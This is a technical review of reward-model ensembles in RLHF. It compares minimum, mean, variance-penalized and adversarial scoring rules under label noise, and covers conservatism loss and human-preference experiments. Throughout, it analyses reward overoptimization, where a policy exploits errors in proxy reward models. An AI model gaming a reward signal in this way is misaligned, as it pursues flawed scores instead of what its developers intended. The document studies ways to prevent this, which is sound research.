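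The PPO comparison uses only the minimum to aggregate rewards. It compares a single reward model, an ensemble of three separate models, and a "multi-head" model, which needs less compute and has three output layers sharing one network. With the single model, gold reward rose and then fell. The multi-head model largely avoided the fall and reached a gold reward similar to the full ensemble's.

The paper plots the multi-head model against the single model and, separately, against the full ensemble, because the reward scales differ. The evidence that the full ensemble beats a single model is therefore indirect. The listed PPO settings also don't include the strength of a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether taking the minimum reward prevented overoptimization alone or in combination with a KL penalty.

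The experiment supports the finding that a conservative ensemble helps in PPO, but it can't show that the minimum is better than the mean, since no run used the mean. The paper leaves out uncertainty penalties, citing earlier evidence that they do no better than the minimum. That evidence is consistent with the small differences in win rates above.

Its reason for using three members is weaker. It cites earlier work as finding no gain from a fourth or fifth member, but Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gap between three and four, and little difference between four and five. Results with three members may therefore understate how well worst-case scoring can work, although a larger ensemble takes considerable compute when each member is nearly as big as the policy.

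## How label noise changes the comparison

When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the preference labels, the ensembles' lead over single reward models in best-of-n sampling grew, and mean scoring began to overoptimize. Flipped labels compress the scores a reward model learns and increase disagreement among ensemble members, and a variance penalty is sensitive to both changes.

### How flips compress the scores

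Suppose people prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability p, and someone then flips each label with probability e. The recorded label favors y₂ either because it did so originally and escaped flipping, or because it favored y₁ and the flip reversed it:

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference that fits p′ is log[p′/(1 − p′)]. Flips shrink it as follows:

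| True preference | Difference, clean labels | Difference, 25% flipped | Difference, 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.07 | 0.61 |
| 1 | no limit | 1.10 | 0.62 |

When 25% of labels are flipped, a preference probability of 0.9 becomes 0.70, and the implied reward difference falls from 2.20 to 0.85. Even if everyone prefers y₂, a quarter of the labels favor y₁, so the implied difference is at most ln 3, about 1.10. Small differences shrink by half and large ones by much more, so no single rescaling recovers the original values.

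The flips preserve the order of the two responses as long as e is below 0.5. In that case p′ is above 0.5 whenever p is, so with unlimited data a reward model would still learn which response is better.

The labels for one pair can support a score gap of at most 1.10, but actual gaps can be larger. If everyone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and 25% of the labels in each pair are flipped, the best-fitting scores put neighbouring responses about 0.76 apart and A 1.51 above C. A network can also exceed the limit by memorizing labels. Coste and colleagues have one label per pair, and a network that memorizes a flipped label can score the worse response higher by any margin.

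A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The same algebra works for a reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − e)·(loss on the recorded label) − e·(loss on the reversed label)] / (1 − 2e).

This equals the loss on the clean labels when averaged over the random flips, so it restores the original scale. But at e = 0.25, each label on a pair with equal scores, including a wrong one, pushes the scores apart twice as hard as before. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, so the 25% in the synthetic experiments is above that range.

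### A penalty weight tuned on clean labels

The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, so a λ chosen on clean labels has a different effect on noisy ones. The size of the difference depends on how the noise changes disagreement within the ensemble.

If a response leads its rival by 2.20 in the ensemble mean but has a variance 3 points higher, the extra penalty at λ = 0.5 is 1.5, and the response wins by 0.70. With 25% of labels flipped, the lead falls to 0.85. If the members' disagreement shrank in the same proportion, the extra variance would fall to 0.45 and the penalty to 0.22, so the penalty would offset only 26% of the lead instead of 68%. If the extra variance stayed at 3, the penalty would still be 1.5 and the response would lose by 0.65.

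Coste and colleagues measured higher disagreement with noisy labels, which suggests the second case, or beyond it. The same λ therefore probably penalizes disagreement more heavily, relative to the differences in mean score, than it did on clean data.

Label noise that halves the scale of the scores may call for a larger λ, the weight on the variance penalty. In the Bayesian calculation, the ideal λ is proportional to a response's lead over the average divided by the variance of true rewards, both measured on the scale of the scores. Halving the scale halves the lead and quarters the variance, so the ideal λ doubles from 0.5 to 1, and a developer who keeps it at 0.5 penalizes variance too little. However, the calculation assumes that the members' errors are independent, which is a poor assumption when every member trains on the same flipped labels.

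In practice, the choice of λ, the weight on the variance penalty, seems to matter less than the arithmetic suggests. Coste and colleagues varied λ with clean labels and with 25% label noise, and describe final performance as robust to it in both cases.

The compression also makes any given KL penalty stronger. When score differences halve, a β of 0.01 restrains the policy about as much as 0.02 did before. Even so, mean scoring did best with a β ten times larger once the labels were noisy.

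### Disagreement during PPO

Coste and colleagues tracked the variance across their five 44M reward models while PPO trained the policy:

| Labels | Variance at the start | Change under the mean | Change under mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | low | almost 3 times higher | relatively small rise |
| 25% flipped | much higher | about 2.5 times higher | about 20% higher |

Under mean scoring, the variance grows by a slightly smaller factor with noisy labels than with clean ones, but by a larger absolute amount. If it started at 1 with clean labels and at 4 with noisy ones (invented numbers), it would rise to 3 and 10 respectively. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 slightly reduced the variance at the end of training.

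They argue that mean scoring lets the policy exploit any member that overrates a response, and that the variance penalty prevents this. The measurements fit this explanation, but the penalty also directly trains the policy toward low disagreement. The policy could keep variance equally low by writing good responses or by finding bad ones that all five members overrate. The evidence that the responses were better comes from the gold reward.

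The λ used in these runs isn't entirely clear. The text gives 0.1 for the noisy run, which matches the example PPO setting in *llm optimization*. The win-rate tables give 0.5, the code's default for best-of-n. For the 44M models, those tables use a single row label for both the best-of-n and PPO columns, so 0.5 may be correct only for best-of-n. Alternatively, Coste and colleagues may have run PPO with both values.

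If one member of five overrates a response and the other four are accurate, a λ of 0.5 lets the policy's reward rise with the error until the error reaches 1.25 points. With a λ of 0.1, the reward rises until the error reaches 6.25 points. That is very large on the compressed scale of the table above, so a λ of 0.1 should hardly have restrained the policy. Yet the variance rose by only 20%. Perhaps the raw scores were spread over several points because the proxies had partly memorized their labels, or perhaps the other members underrated the responses that one member overrated. In either case, a λ of 0.1 has no obvious meaning for a developer whose reward models have a different scale.

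### The same flips in every member

All five members trained on the same set of about 11,500 flipped labels, so they share the noise and differ only in how they fit it.

Random flips mostly cancel out for common features of responses, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, but they may not cancel out for rare features. If a feature decides only three comparisons, the chance that at least two of the three labels are flipped is 16% at a flip rate of 25%. All five members are then trained on evidence for the wrong preference, and they are likely to learn it together. With ten comparisons, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is 2%. A strong optimizer is also likely to end up at responses with rare features, since it searches for unusual responses with high scores.

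Afrin and Shihab's formulas for shared errors imply that an ensemble can detect only part of the error from label noise. Suppose flipped labels add an error variance of 1.0 to each member, of which 0.6 is shared. Averaging five members reduces the added error variance only from 1.0 to 0.68, and their disagreement is only 0.32. The rise in disagreement that Coste and colleagues measured is evidence of noise, but it reflects only the part of the error that differs between seeds.

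*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* trains each ensemble member on a different part of the dataset and treats the members' rewards as independent estimates before taking the minimum. A flipped label then distorts one member's estimate, and the other estimates can disagree with it.

Splitting the comparisons among ensemble members leaves each member with less data. In simple statistical models the error variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so a member trained on a fifth of the comparisons has five times the variance, and averaging five such members only matches the accuracy of one model trained on everything. Splitting therefore makes the members' disagreement a better measure of label noise but doesn't make the mean more accurate. Training every member on the full dataset, as Coste and colleagues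 did, is sensible for the mean but gives worst-case and variance-penalized scoring a weaker signal of label noise.

Collecting five independent labels for each comparison would help both. A majority vote among five labels, each wrong 25% of the time, is wrong about 10% of the time. Few developers would pay for five times as many labels, but in a synthetic experiment they are free, because the experimenter can draw new random flips for each member. Doing so would show how much of the ensemble's remaining error comes from the shared flips.

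### Runs with 35% noise

Coste and colleagues repeated the best-of-n and PPO experiments for 44M proxies with 35% of labels flipped and, in PPO, a KL penalty of 0.01. They conclude that the ensembles' gains and protection against overoptimization hold at this noise level. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no win rates.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label flipped with probability e carries at most (1 − 2e)² as much information about a score difference as a clean one. This limit is 0.25 at a 25% flip rate and 0.09 at 35%, so 46,000 labels with 35% flipped carry at most about as much information as 4,000 clean ones. The chance that at least two of three labels on a rare feature are wrong also rises, from 16% at a 25% flip rate to 28% at 35%.

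Coste and colleagues flip 25% of labels to match agreement rates of 60% to 75% between human annotators, but this is probably more noise than those rates imply. If two annotators each err independently at rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). Agreement of 75% then corresponds to a flip rate of about 15%, and agreement of 60% to about 28%. A flip rate of 25% gives 62.5% agreement, near the bottom of the cited range, and a flip rate of 35% gives 54.5%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

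The extra PPO run, at 35% noise, probably puts the mean at a disadvantage, because it uses a KL penalty of 0.01 and the mean did best with 0.1 at 25% noise. The run supports the claim that ensembles still help when labels are very noisy, but it is weak evidence of how much the conservative rules improve on a well-tuned mean.

### Random flips and real annotators

Unlike random flips, human errors often depend on what a response contains. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists, among the common sources of error in preference data, verbosity bias, which arises because longer answers look more helpful. *RE-PO* mentions inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort feedback as other sources.

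The difference between random and systematic label noise matters most when a bias reverses a preference. Suppose the longer of two answers is worse by 0.5 on the score scale, but annotators' preference for length adds 1.0 to its score. They then prefer the longer answer 62% of the time. Every member trained on enough of these labels learns to score it 0.5 higher, and since the members agree, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all favor it. More data with the same bias only makes the members more confident. With 25% random flips and no bias, the labels would still favor the shorter answer, 56% to 44%.

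Some systematic errors are less harmful. Careless annotators, for example, might tend to pick whichever answer appears first. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that this bias is equivalent to symmetric flips when each position is equally likely to hold the better answer. If annotators never err when the better answer comes first and err half the time when it comes second, the effect is the same as flipping 25% of labels at random. Randomizing the order therefore turns a position bias into the kind of noise that Coste and colleagues studied. It doesn't remove a preference for longer answers, because an answer's length doesn't depend on its position.

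Human errors also cluster on hard cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and it estimates a noise rate of 39% for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. That is higher than the rate in even the noisiest synthetic run, although an estimate like this may count reasonable differences of taste as errors. Noise on close calls does relatively little harm, because the two answers are similar in quality and the Bradley-Terry model already predicts split labels on such pairs. Random flips are as frequent on obvious pairs as on close ones, so in this respect they are more harmful than human noise.

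Some researchers think label noise has more structure than this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in an annotator's state during a session distort labels in ways that persist after reward modeling. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports inconsistencies associated with prompt framing and content type. It acknowledges the objections that richer noise models could account for these inconsistencies and that their effect on trained models may be negligible.

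The large gains under noise in the synthetic results are evidence that ensembles protect against random error, the kind they handle best. Some human label noise is also random, especially in low-effort feedback, and the gains should carry over there. If a dataset's errors mostly reflect tastes that annotators share, an ensemble would gain less at the same error rate, and worst-case and variance-penalized scoring would have little disagreement between members to use.

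### Varying the type of noise

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests label noise on single reward models, not ensembles. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, with either systematic shifts in the labels or random labels. The shifts barely changed accuracy on RewardBench or RM-Bench. With 25% of labels randomized, accuracy was still competitive with the noise-free model, at 0.804 on RewardBench and 0.655 on RM-Bench. With every label randomized, it fell to 0.532 and 0.452. The noise reduced accuracy least on safety questions and more on hard chat and reasoning questions.

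Stability under systematic shifts is limited evidence of robustness to rater bias. The shifts imitate miscalibrated raters, and a rater who is consistently too generous can still rank answers correctly, whereas a preference for longer answers changes the ranking. Benchmark accuracy also doesn't measure how reward models behave under optimization pressure, which exposes the errors that matter here.

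*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* defends against the errors that optimization exposes by penalizing tokens that the reward model's training data do not support. This penalty can apply even when the reward models in an ensemble agree about a response. In the paper's tests, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons between supported responses but only 58% of those between unsupported ones. The penalty would miss long answers that annotators overrated, because they are part of the training data and would count as supported.

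A small change to the gold-model method would test the aggregation rules directly. Before labeling, the experimenter could add a length bonus to the gold score, large enough to reverse 25% of the labels and so match the error rate of the random-flip runs. The experimenter would then judge the policies by the original gold score. Disagreement among the reward models should start lower, because the wrong labels would be consistent with one another, and the minimum and the variance penalty should have a smaller advantage over the mean.

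## Reward lost to excess conservatism

A conservative rule helps when it lowers the score of a response that the ensemble has overrated, but it does harm when it lowers the score of a good response because the members disagree about it. The optimizer then favors a worse response, and the gold reward lost this way is the conservatism loss. A strong KL penalty also reduces gold reward, because it keeps the policy near its starting point and the policy misses better responses even when all the members agree about them.

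### Measuring the two losses

In best-of-n, an experimenter can compare two scoring rules prompt by prompt. Suppose the mean and the minimum are each used to choose from the same candidates for 1,000 prompts, and they pick the same response on 600 of them. On 250 prompts the minimum's choice has a gold reward 0.8 higher, and on 150 it is 0.5 lower. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the minimum gains 0.2 and loses 0.075, for a net gain of 0.125. Reporting only the net gain would leave out the reward lost on the 150 prompts where the minimum chose a worse response.

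Some of that 0.075 is due to chance, because any two imperfect rules will sometimes choose differently, and each will sometimes do better. Comparing the means of two separately trained ensembles would show how much.

For the variance penalty, a more direct method is to regress the candidates' gold reward on the ensemble mean and variance, with a separate constant for each prompt. If the coefficients are p on the mean and −q on the variance, the best λ for a rule of this form is q/p, and anything above it is excess conservatism. If high-disagreement responses are no worse than others with the same mean score, q is zero and any penalty loses reward. The regression should use high-scoring candidates, because the selected response will be one of them.

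PPO generates its own responses, so there is no common pool to compare. The experimenter needs a grid of runs that varies λ (or c) and the KL coefficient β together, with both starting at zero. For five members, c from 0 to 2 runs from the mean to a bound at least as harsh as the minimum. Each run should report its peak gold reward as well as its final one, as in this invented example:

| Run | Peak gold reward | Final gold reward |
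|---|---|---|
| Mean, β = 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean, β = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Minimum, β = 0 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

Peak gold reward is 0.1 lower with minimum scoring than with mean scoring, and this gap is the reward lost to conservatism. Adding a KL penalty to mean scoring lowers its peak by 0.2 but raises its final reward by the same amount. Minimum scoring has the highest final reward of the three runs, so a comparison of final rewards doesn't show its loss. A developer who can't see gold reward will still prefer the minimum, although the peaks show that more reward was attainable. The experimenter should average several seeds before taking the peak, to limit the optimizer's curse.

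### Ensemble size

Coste and colleagues varied the ensemble size, λ and the KL penalty, and plotted final gold reward each time. Final gold reward reflects both what a rule lost to conservatism and what it saved by preventing overoptimization, so the sweeps don't separate the two. In the KL sweep, the conservative rules matched or beat single reward models at every penalty, but that comparison can't show whether they gave up reward that mean scoring would have kept.

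In the sweep over ensemble size, final gold reward is noticeably higher with four members than with three, and in most cases about the same with five as with four. The sweep covers best-of-n and PPO, all three rules, and both clean and noisy labels. Coste and colleagues conclude that four or five members are likely to work best, with diminishing returns after that.

Averaging alone would not produce such a sharp bend. The part of the error variance that averaging can remove is proportional to 1/k for k members. Adding a fourth member therefore reduces it by 1/12 of its single-member value and adding a fifth by 1/20, so the second reduction should be 60% as large as the first. A clear gain followed by almost none suggests that the result was partly luck, for example because the fourth model happened to be a good one.

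The sweep is also too short to show whether the minimum becomes too conservative as members are added. The minimum falls further below the mean with each added member, but going from three to five members widens the average gap by only about 0.3 standard deviations of the members' noise. If the minimum does become too conservative, its performance should start to fall at ten or twenty members while the mean's keeps rising slowly. Coste and colleagues warn that the minimum's conservatism can reduce performance, but the only sign of this in their win rates is the best-of-n result with 1.3B proxies, where the minimum trailed the mean by about a point.

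### Why the λ curve is flat

In the same experiments, final gold reward barely changes with λ, whatever the ensemble size and with or without label noise. Coste and colleagues conclude that developers may not need to tune λ at all. Their text gives only two of the λ values, 0.5 and 0.1, and the rest are on the plot axes.

A flat curve could mean that the penalty removes bad responses at no cost, or that it seldom changes which response wins. For best-of-n, a simple model helps to tell these apart. Assume that all the quantities are roughly normal and that the members' variance is uncorrelated with their mean score. The gain in gold reward is then proportional to the correlation between the combined score and the gold reward. Let h be the standard deviation of the variance across candidates, divided by the standard deviation of the mean score. With t = λh, and t* for its value at the best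 λ, the share of the best possible gain is

(1 + t·t*) / √[(1 + t²)(1 + t*²)].

If the best λ is 0.5, the shares are:

| λ | h = 0.2 (disagreement varies little) | h = 2 (disagreement varies a lot) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean rule) | 99.5% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 2 | 96% | 86% |

In the middle column, any penalty from zero to twice the best value gives almost the same result, because the penalty rarely affects the outcome. In the right-hand column the penalty matters a great deal, yet doubling it from its best value lowers the result by only 5%. A sweep that starts at λ = 0.5 could look fairly flat in both cases, but including λ = 0 would distinguish them.

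The mean rule supplies that value. In best-of-n with 44M proxies and noisy labels, the mean's win rate was only 0.4 points below that of mean minus variance, so the penalty seems to have made little difference there. The gap was wider with 7M proxies, and that result is harder to dismiss. Counting the prompts on which the selected response changes as λ goes from 0 to 0.5 would be a more direct check.

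In PPO, by contrast, the penalty clearly kept disagreement from growing as it did under mean scoring. Suppose moving a distance d towards responses that one member overrates adds a·d to the ensemble mean and v·d² to the variance. The penalized score a·d − λ·v·d² is highest at d = a/(2λv), so the policy moves only a fifth as far at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 0.1. If it already moves only a short distance at λ = 0.1, raising λ to 0.5 hardly changes the gold reward.

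The same formula applies to good responses that cause disagreement, so a larger λ would cut progress towards them by the same factor. Since final gold reward stayed flat, good responses probably didn't cause much disagreement in these runs. This is modest evidence that conservatism reduced reward only slightly, for one family of small models and the values of λ that Coste and colleagues tried.

### One worst case for the whole policy

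Suppose one ensemble member scores response X at 3 and response Y at 1, while a second scores X at 1 and Y at 3. A policy that writes each response half the time averages 2 under either member. Under the minimum, both responses score 1, so the policy averages 1. The minimum is more pessimistic than either member because it takes each response's score from a different member.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, build a method around this difference. Their adversary must pick a single reward function for the whole policy. It doesn't choose from an ensemble. It chooses from a region around one trained reward model, whose score is φ̂·e(x, y), where e(x, y) is the list of numbers that the network's last layer computes for a response (its embedding) and φ̂ is a list of learned weights.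 The method, AdvPO, solves

max over π, min over φ of { E_π[φ·e(x, y)] − E_ref[φ·e(x, y_ref)] − β·KL },

where y_ref is an acceptable reference response and φ must satisfy √[(φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂)] ≤ b. The matrix M adds up the embeddings in the preference data, each multiplied by its own transpose, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The region is therefore narrow in directions that the data cover well and wide elsewhere.

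The inner problem has an exact solution. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the average reference embedding. The adversary moves φ from φ̂ against the direction M⁻¹g until it reaches the edge of the region, which leaves

φ̂·g − b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

A per-response penalty would instead compute the square root for each response and average the results. The length of an average vector never exceeds the average length of the vectors, so AdvPO's penalty is never larger than the per-response one. For example, with b = 1 and M equal to the identity matrix, two responses whose embeddings differ from the reference by (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have a penalty of 5. The average difference is (3, 0), so AdvPO subtracts only 3.

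This proof compares two penalties built from the same region with the same b. Mean minus variance uses a different measure of uncertainty and has its own λ, which a developer can lower to make the penalty as mild as they like. A milder penalty also isn't necessarily better, so the case for AdvPO depends on experiments.

### What the AdvPO experiments compare

Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPO with PPO in a gold-model test with 7-billion-parameter proxies and policies, a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 30% of the labels flipped. They set the KL coefficient to zero for both methods to provoke the worst overoptimization. PPO's gold reward rose and then fell, while AdvPO's stayed high. The test shows that AdvPO beats unprotected PPO, but it includes no ensemble, so it doesn't measure how much reward the ensemble rules lose.

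The ensembles appear in a second test, with reward models trained on human preferences for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people voted whenever its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives AdvPO's wins minus its losses, in percentage points:

| Opponent | Dialogue (200 prompts) | Summaries (100 prompts) |
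|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11 | 57 |
| PPO with reference responses | 10 | 16 |
| Per-response penalty, same uncertainty measure | 11.5 | 37 |
| Per-response penalty, ensemble of three 3B models | 12.5 | 57 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 6 | 57 |

The third row is the closest test of the argument about pessimism because the two methods measure uncertainty in the same way. AdvPO wins on both tasks. The standard error is about 5 points for dialogue and 9 for summaries, so the dialogue result is only about two standard errors from zero.

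AdvPO uses reference responses and the per-response penalty does not, which complicates the comparison. On summaries, full AdvPO beats the version without references by 57 points (last row), but beats the per-response penalty by only 37. Margins against a common opponent don't always rank methods correctly, but these suggest that AdvPO without references would have lost to the per-response penalty, which Zhang and colleagues call too pessimistic. Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries therefore seems to come from the references. On dialogue, the references matter less, and the other margins are smaller too.

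The ensemble does no better against AdvPO than plain PPO does. Too much caution could explain this, but so could weaker reward models, since Zhang and colleagues used three 3B models to match the size of one 7B model. They also used fewer models than the four or five that Coste and colleagues recommend.

AdvPO also received more tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried four values of b² (1, 5, 10 and 15) and kept the one that gave the highest validation reward while holding uncertainty steady. They report no such search for the ensemble's penalty weight. They chose PPO checkpoints by validation reward alone, but for AdvPO they also looked for stable uncertainty. They did build two versions of the LoRA ensemble, whose members share most of their weights to save compute, and reported the better one. It lost to AdvPO by 46.5 points on dialogue and 68 on summaries.

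The AdvPO implementation notes describe another way a penalty can lead to lost reward. Subtracting a penalty makes the rewards smaller, which, without rescaling, acts like a lower learning rate. AdvPO therefore scales its rewards back up to their original size. If the other methods' rewards were not rescaled too, part of AdvPO's lead may come from faster learning rather than from differences in which responses each method prefers.

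### Mixing the nominal score with the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, object that optimizing only the worst case gives mediocre results everywhere. They propose a compromise:

J = w·J_nominal + (1 − w)·J_worst.

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary training on one score, and w = 0 gives the pure worst case. (They call the weight λ, but it works in the opposite direction to the λ of the variance penalty.)

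The ensemble is one network with five scoring heads, each trained on a fifth of the data. Every head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the nominal score is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. In the formula, J_worst is the lowest average reward that any one reward function gives the policy, as in AdvPO. But the experiments appear to use the lowest head score for each response, which is the ordinary minimum rule.

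They ran PPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with six values of w and measured accuracy on standard benchmarks, not gold reward. The plain averages over the 15 benchmarks scored as accuracy are:

| w | After 200 steps | After 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure worst case) | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| 0.2 | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| 0.4 | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| 0.6 | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| 0.8 | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| 1 (nominal score only) | 62.8% | 63.0% |

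The model scored 62.8% before training. After 200 steps, pure worst-case scoring was half a point behind the best mixture, apparently because it is more cautious. By 800 steps the gap had closed, and only the settings that rely most on the nominal score were clearly worse. In this experiment, pure worst-case scoring slowed learning at first but didn't lower the final result, so the data don't support the claim that it is mediocre.

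The benchmarks are only a loose guide to reward, because they measure knowledge and reasoning, not the quality of open-ended answers. They are also noisy, so differences of a few tenths of a point between mixtures mean little. The averages above exclude a sixteenth benchmark, EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model reads emotions, because the untrained model scores 61.7 on it in one set of results and 64.9 in the other.

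Yan and colleagues also compared the minimum with the maximum, the highest head's score. The minimum did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks and the maximum on 3. The average of the heads fell between the two, and accuracy under it tended to decline late in training. These results favour conservative scoring over optimistic scoring, and mildly over averaging. A mixture with w = 0.6 beat the average on most of the benchmarks where PPO made a real difference. But Yan and colleagues chose the weights 0.4 and 0.6 after seeing results on those same benchmarks, whereas the average has no weight to adjust.

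One of their explanations for the minimum's stability comes from an experiment in which they replaced all five heads' scores with random numbers and trained for 200 steps. Accuracy fell least with a constant reward, more with the lowest of five random scores, and most with a single random score. They attribute this to the minimum's narrower range, which brings it closer to a constant. But the average of five random scores varies even less, so by this reasoning the mean should be more stable still. The experiment therefore gives no reason to choose the minimum over the mean.

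### Penalizing only unfamiliar tokens

BSPO, the method in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, aims to leave the scores of familiar responses unchanged, which would avoid the conservatism loss on them. It responds to the objection that KL penalties, uncertainty penalties and ensembles all change the scores of responses that the reward model can already score accurately, and so may steer the policy away from the best of them.

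BSPO changes the value function, the network that estimates how much reward will follow from each token. If the reward model's training data support a token, its value follows the usual formula. Otherwise the value drops to the lowest possible total, r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. If a policy uses only supported tokens, the penalty does not change those tokens' values. Training provably improves the policy until it reaches the best one that uses only supported tokens.

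In theory, a token is supported if its probability under the training data is above zero. A language model gives every token some probability, so a threshold of zero would exclude nothing, and the implementation uses a small positive threshold instead. This threshold controls how cautious BSPO is, much as λ does for the variance penalty. If one token in a thousand in good answers falls below the threshold, about 23% of good 256-token answers contain at least one such token, and BSPO marks them down.

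The experiments use an 8-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter policy. The baselines include PPO with and without a KL penalty, and four-member ensembles scored by the minimum or by the mean minus variance. BSPO reaches the highest gold reward with every proxy, and most baselines overoptimize.

The paper attributes the ensembles' poor results to all the members overrating the same unfamiliar responses. If so, the ensembles did poorly because they were not cautious enough about those responses. They could also have been too cautious about familiar responses in the same run. Comparing peak gold rewards, or measuring the size of the penalties on familiar responses, would show which problem mattered more.

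Across several KL penalty strengths, gold reward rose only while the policy stayed close to its starting point, whereas with BSPO it kept rising at larger distances. A KL penalty restricts movement in all directions alike, so a strong one also blocks moves towards responses that the reward model scores correctly. Another baseline, constrained PPO, holds the proxy reward near a fixed limit. The experimenters checked gold scores in several trial runs and chose the most conservative limit they found, which protects against overoptimization but may have lowered that baseline's final reward.

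*Pessimism's Paradox* (June 2026) finds that conservative offline training, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset, makes later reward hacking worse. That training adds a penalty to the objective rather than combining the scores of several reward models, so the finding is not evidence that taking the minimum or penalizing variance has the same effect. A developer who starts PPO from a policy trained that way would have to test it with ensemble scoring.

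## Experiments on human preference data

In the synthetic experiments, the labels and the final scores both came from a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues ran the main comparison of aggregation rules on human labels, and conservative rules did less well there. The plain mean was usually the best rule, and no ensemble removed reward hacking completely.

### Three tasks and 25 reward models for each

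The first task is summarizing Reddit posts, where the reward models learn from people's choices between two summaries. The second is writing a helpful assistant's next reply, with about 44,000 human comparisons split evenly between training the reward models and training the policy. The third is summarizing news articles, where the reward models score whether a summary is consistent with its source. These reward models train on labels for single examples, not preferences.

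Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch at three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), five times per size with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretraining ensemble has five members with different pretraining seeds. A fine-tuning ensemble has five members that share one pretrained network, as in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. The members of a pretraining ensemble were also pretrained on different parts of the text corpus, because the seed determines which part is used.

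Fine-tuning ensembles, whose members share a pretraining seed, miss much of the error in a reward model's scores. When a 3B reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Models with the same pretraining seed scored them 2.63, and models with other pretraining seeds scored them 2.35. The disagreement within a fine-tuning ensemble was therefore about half that within a pretraining ensemble, and about a quarter for 220M models.

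T5-XXL and PaLM 2 judged the results. T5-XXL, a larger T5 model, was fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models. Its accuracy on held-out summary comparisons was 79.5%, against 71.4% for the 3B reward models, but on dialogue its lead was smaller, at 71.5% to 69.2%. PaLM 2 is a general language model that was not trained on the preference data. It compared each response with one from the initial policy 16 times, eight in each order, and the majority verdict was used. Because this required so many comparisons, PaLM 2 was used only for the 3B reward models.

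### Best-of-n, rule by rule

With the 3B reward models, T5-XXL preferred the selected response to one from the initial policy on the following percentages of prompts (n = 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue):

| Rule | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Dialogue, pretraining seeds | Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0 | 87.3 | 81.6 | 80.5 |
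| Median | 88.9 | 86.7 | 79.8 | 79.0 |
| Lower confidence bound, c = 1 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 79.7 | 78.8 |
| Minimum | 88.3 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Single reward model | 85.3 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 77.9 |

The opponent here is the initial policy, so these figures are not comparable with the win rates of Coste and colleagues, whose opponents were single reward models.

The mean comes first in every column, though often by a point or less. The other two sizes show a bigger difference between the tasks. Averaged over all three sizes and both kinds of seed, each rule's gain in T5-XXL reward over a single reward model was:

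| Rule | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Lower confidence bound, c = 1 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Minimum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

On dialogue, taking the minimum score across the ensemble gave only about a quarter of the improvement that averaging gave. With 220M models trained from different fine-tuning seeds, the minimum's win rate was 72.5%, slightly below the single model's 72.7%.

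The exception is small reward models on Reddit summaries. With ensembles of 220M-parameter models that differed in pretraining seed, the lower confidence bound won 73.1% of comparisons, the minimum 72.7% and the mean 72.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem in this setting. If individual members are noisy, a penalty for disagreement can remove more noise.

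The median isn't conservative, yet it does worse than the mean almost everywhere, likely in part because it discards information. If the members' errors are normally distributed, the median of five scores has about 43% more variance than their mean. The extra variance affects the score of every response, while the median helps only on responses where one or two members are wildly wrong.

The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the choice of scoring rule. Under the mean rule, pretraining ensembles gained about three times as much as fine-tuning ensembles on summaries and about twice as much on dialogue. On summaries, at every size, the worst-performing rule with pretraining ensembles yielded more reward than the best-performing rule with fine-tuning ensembles.

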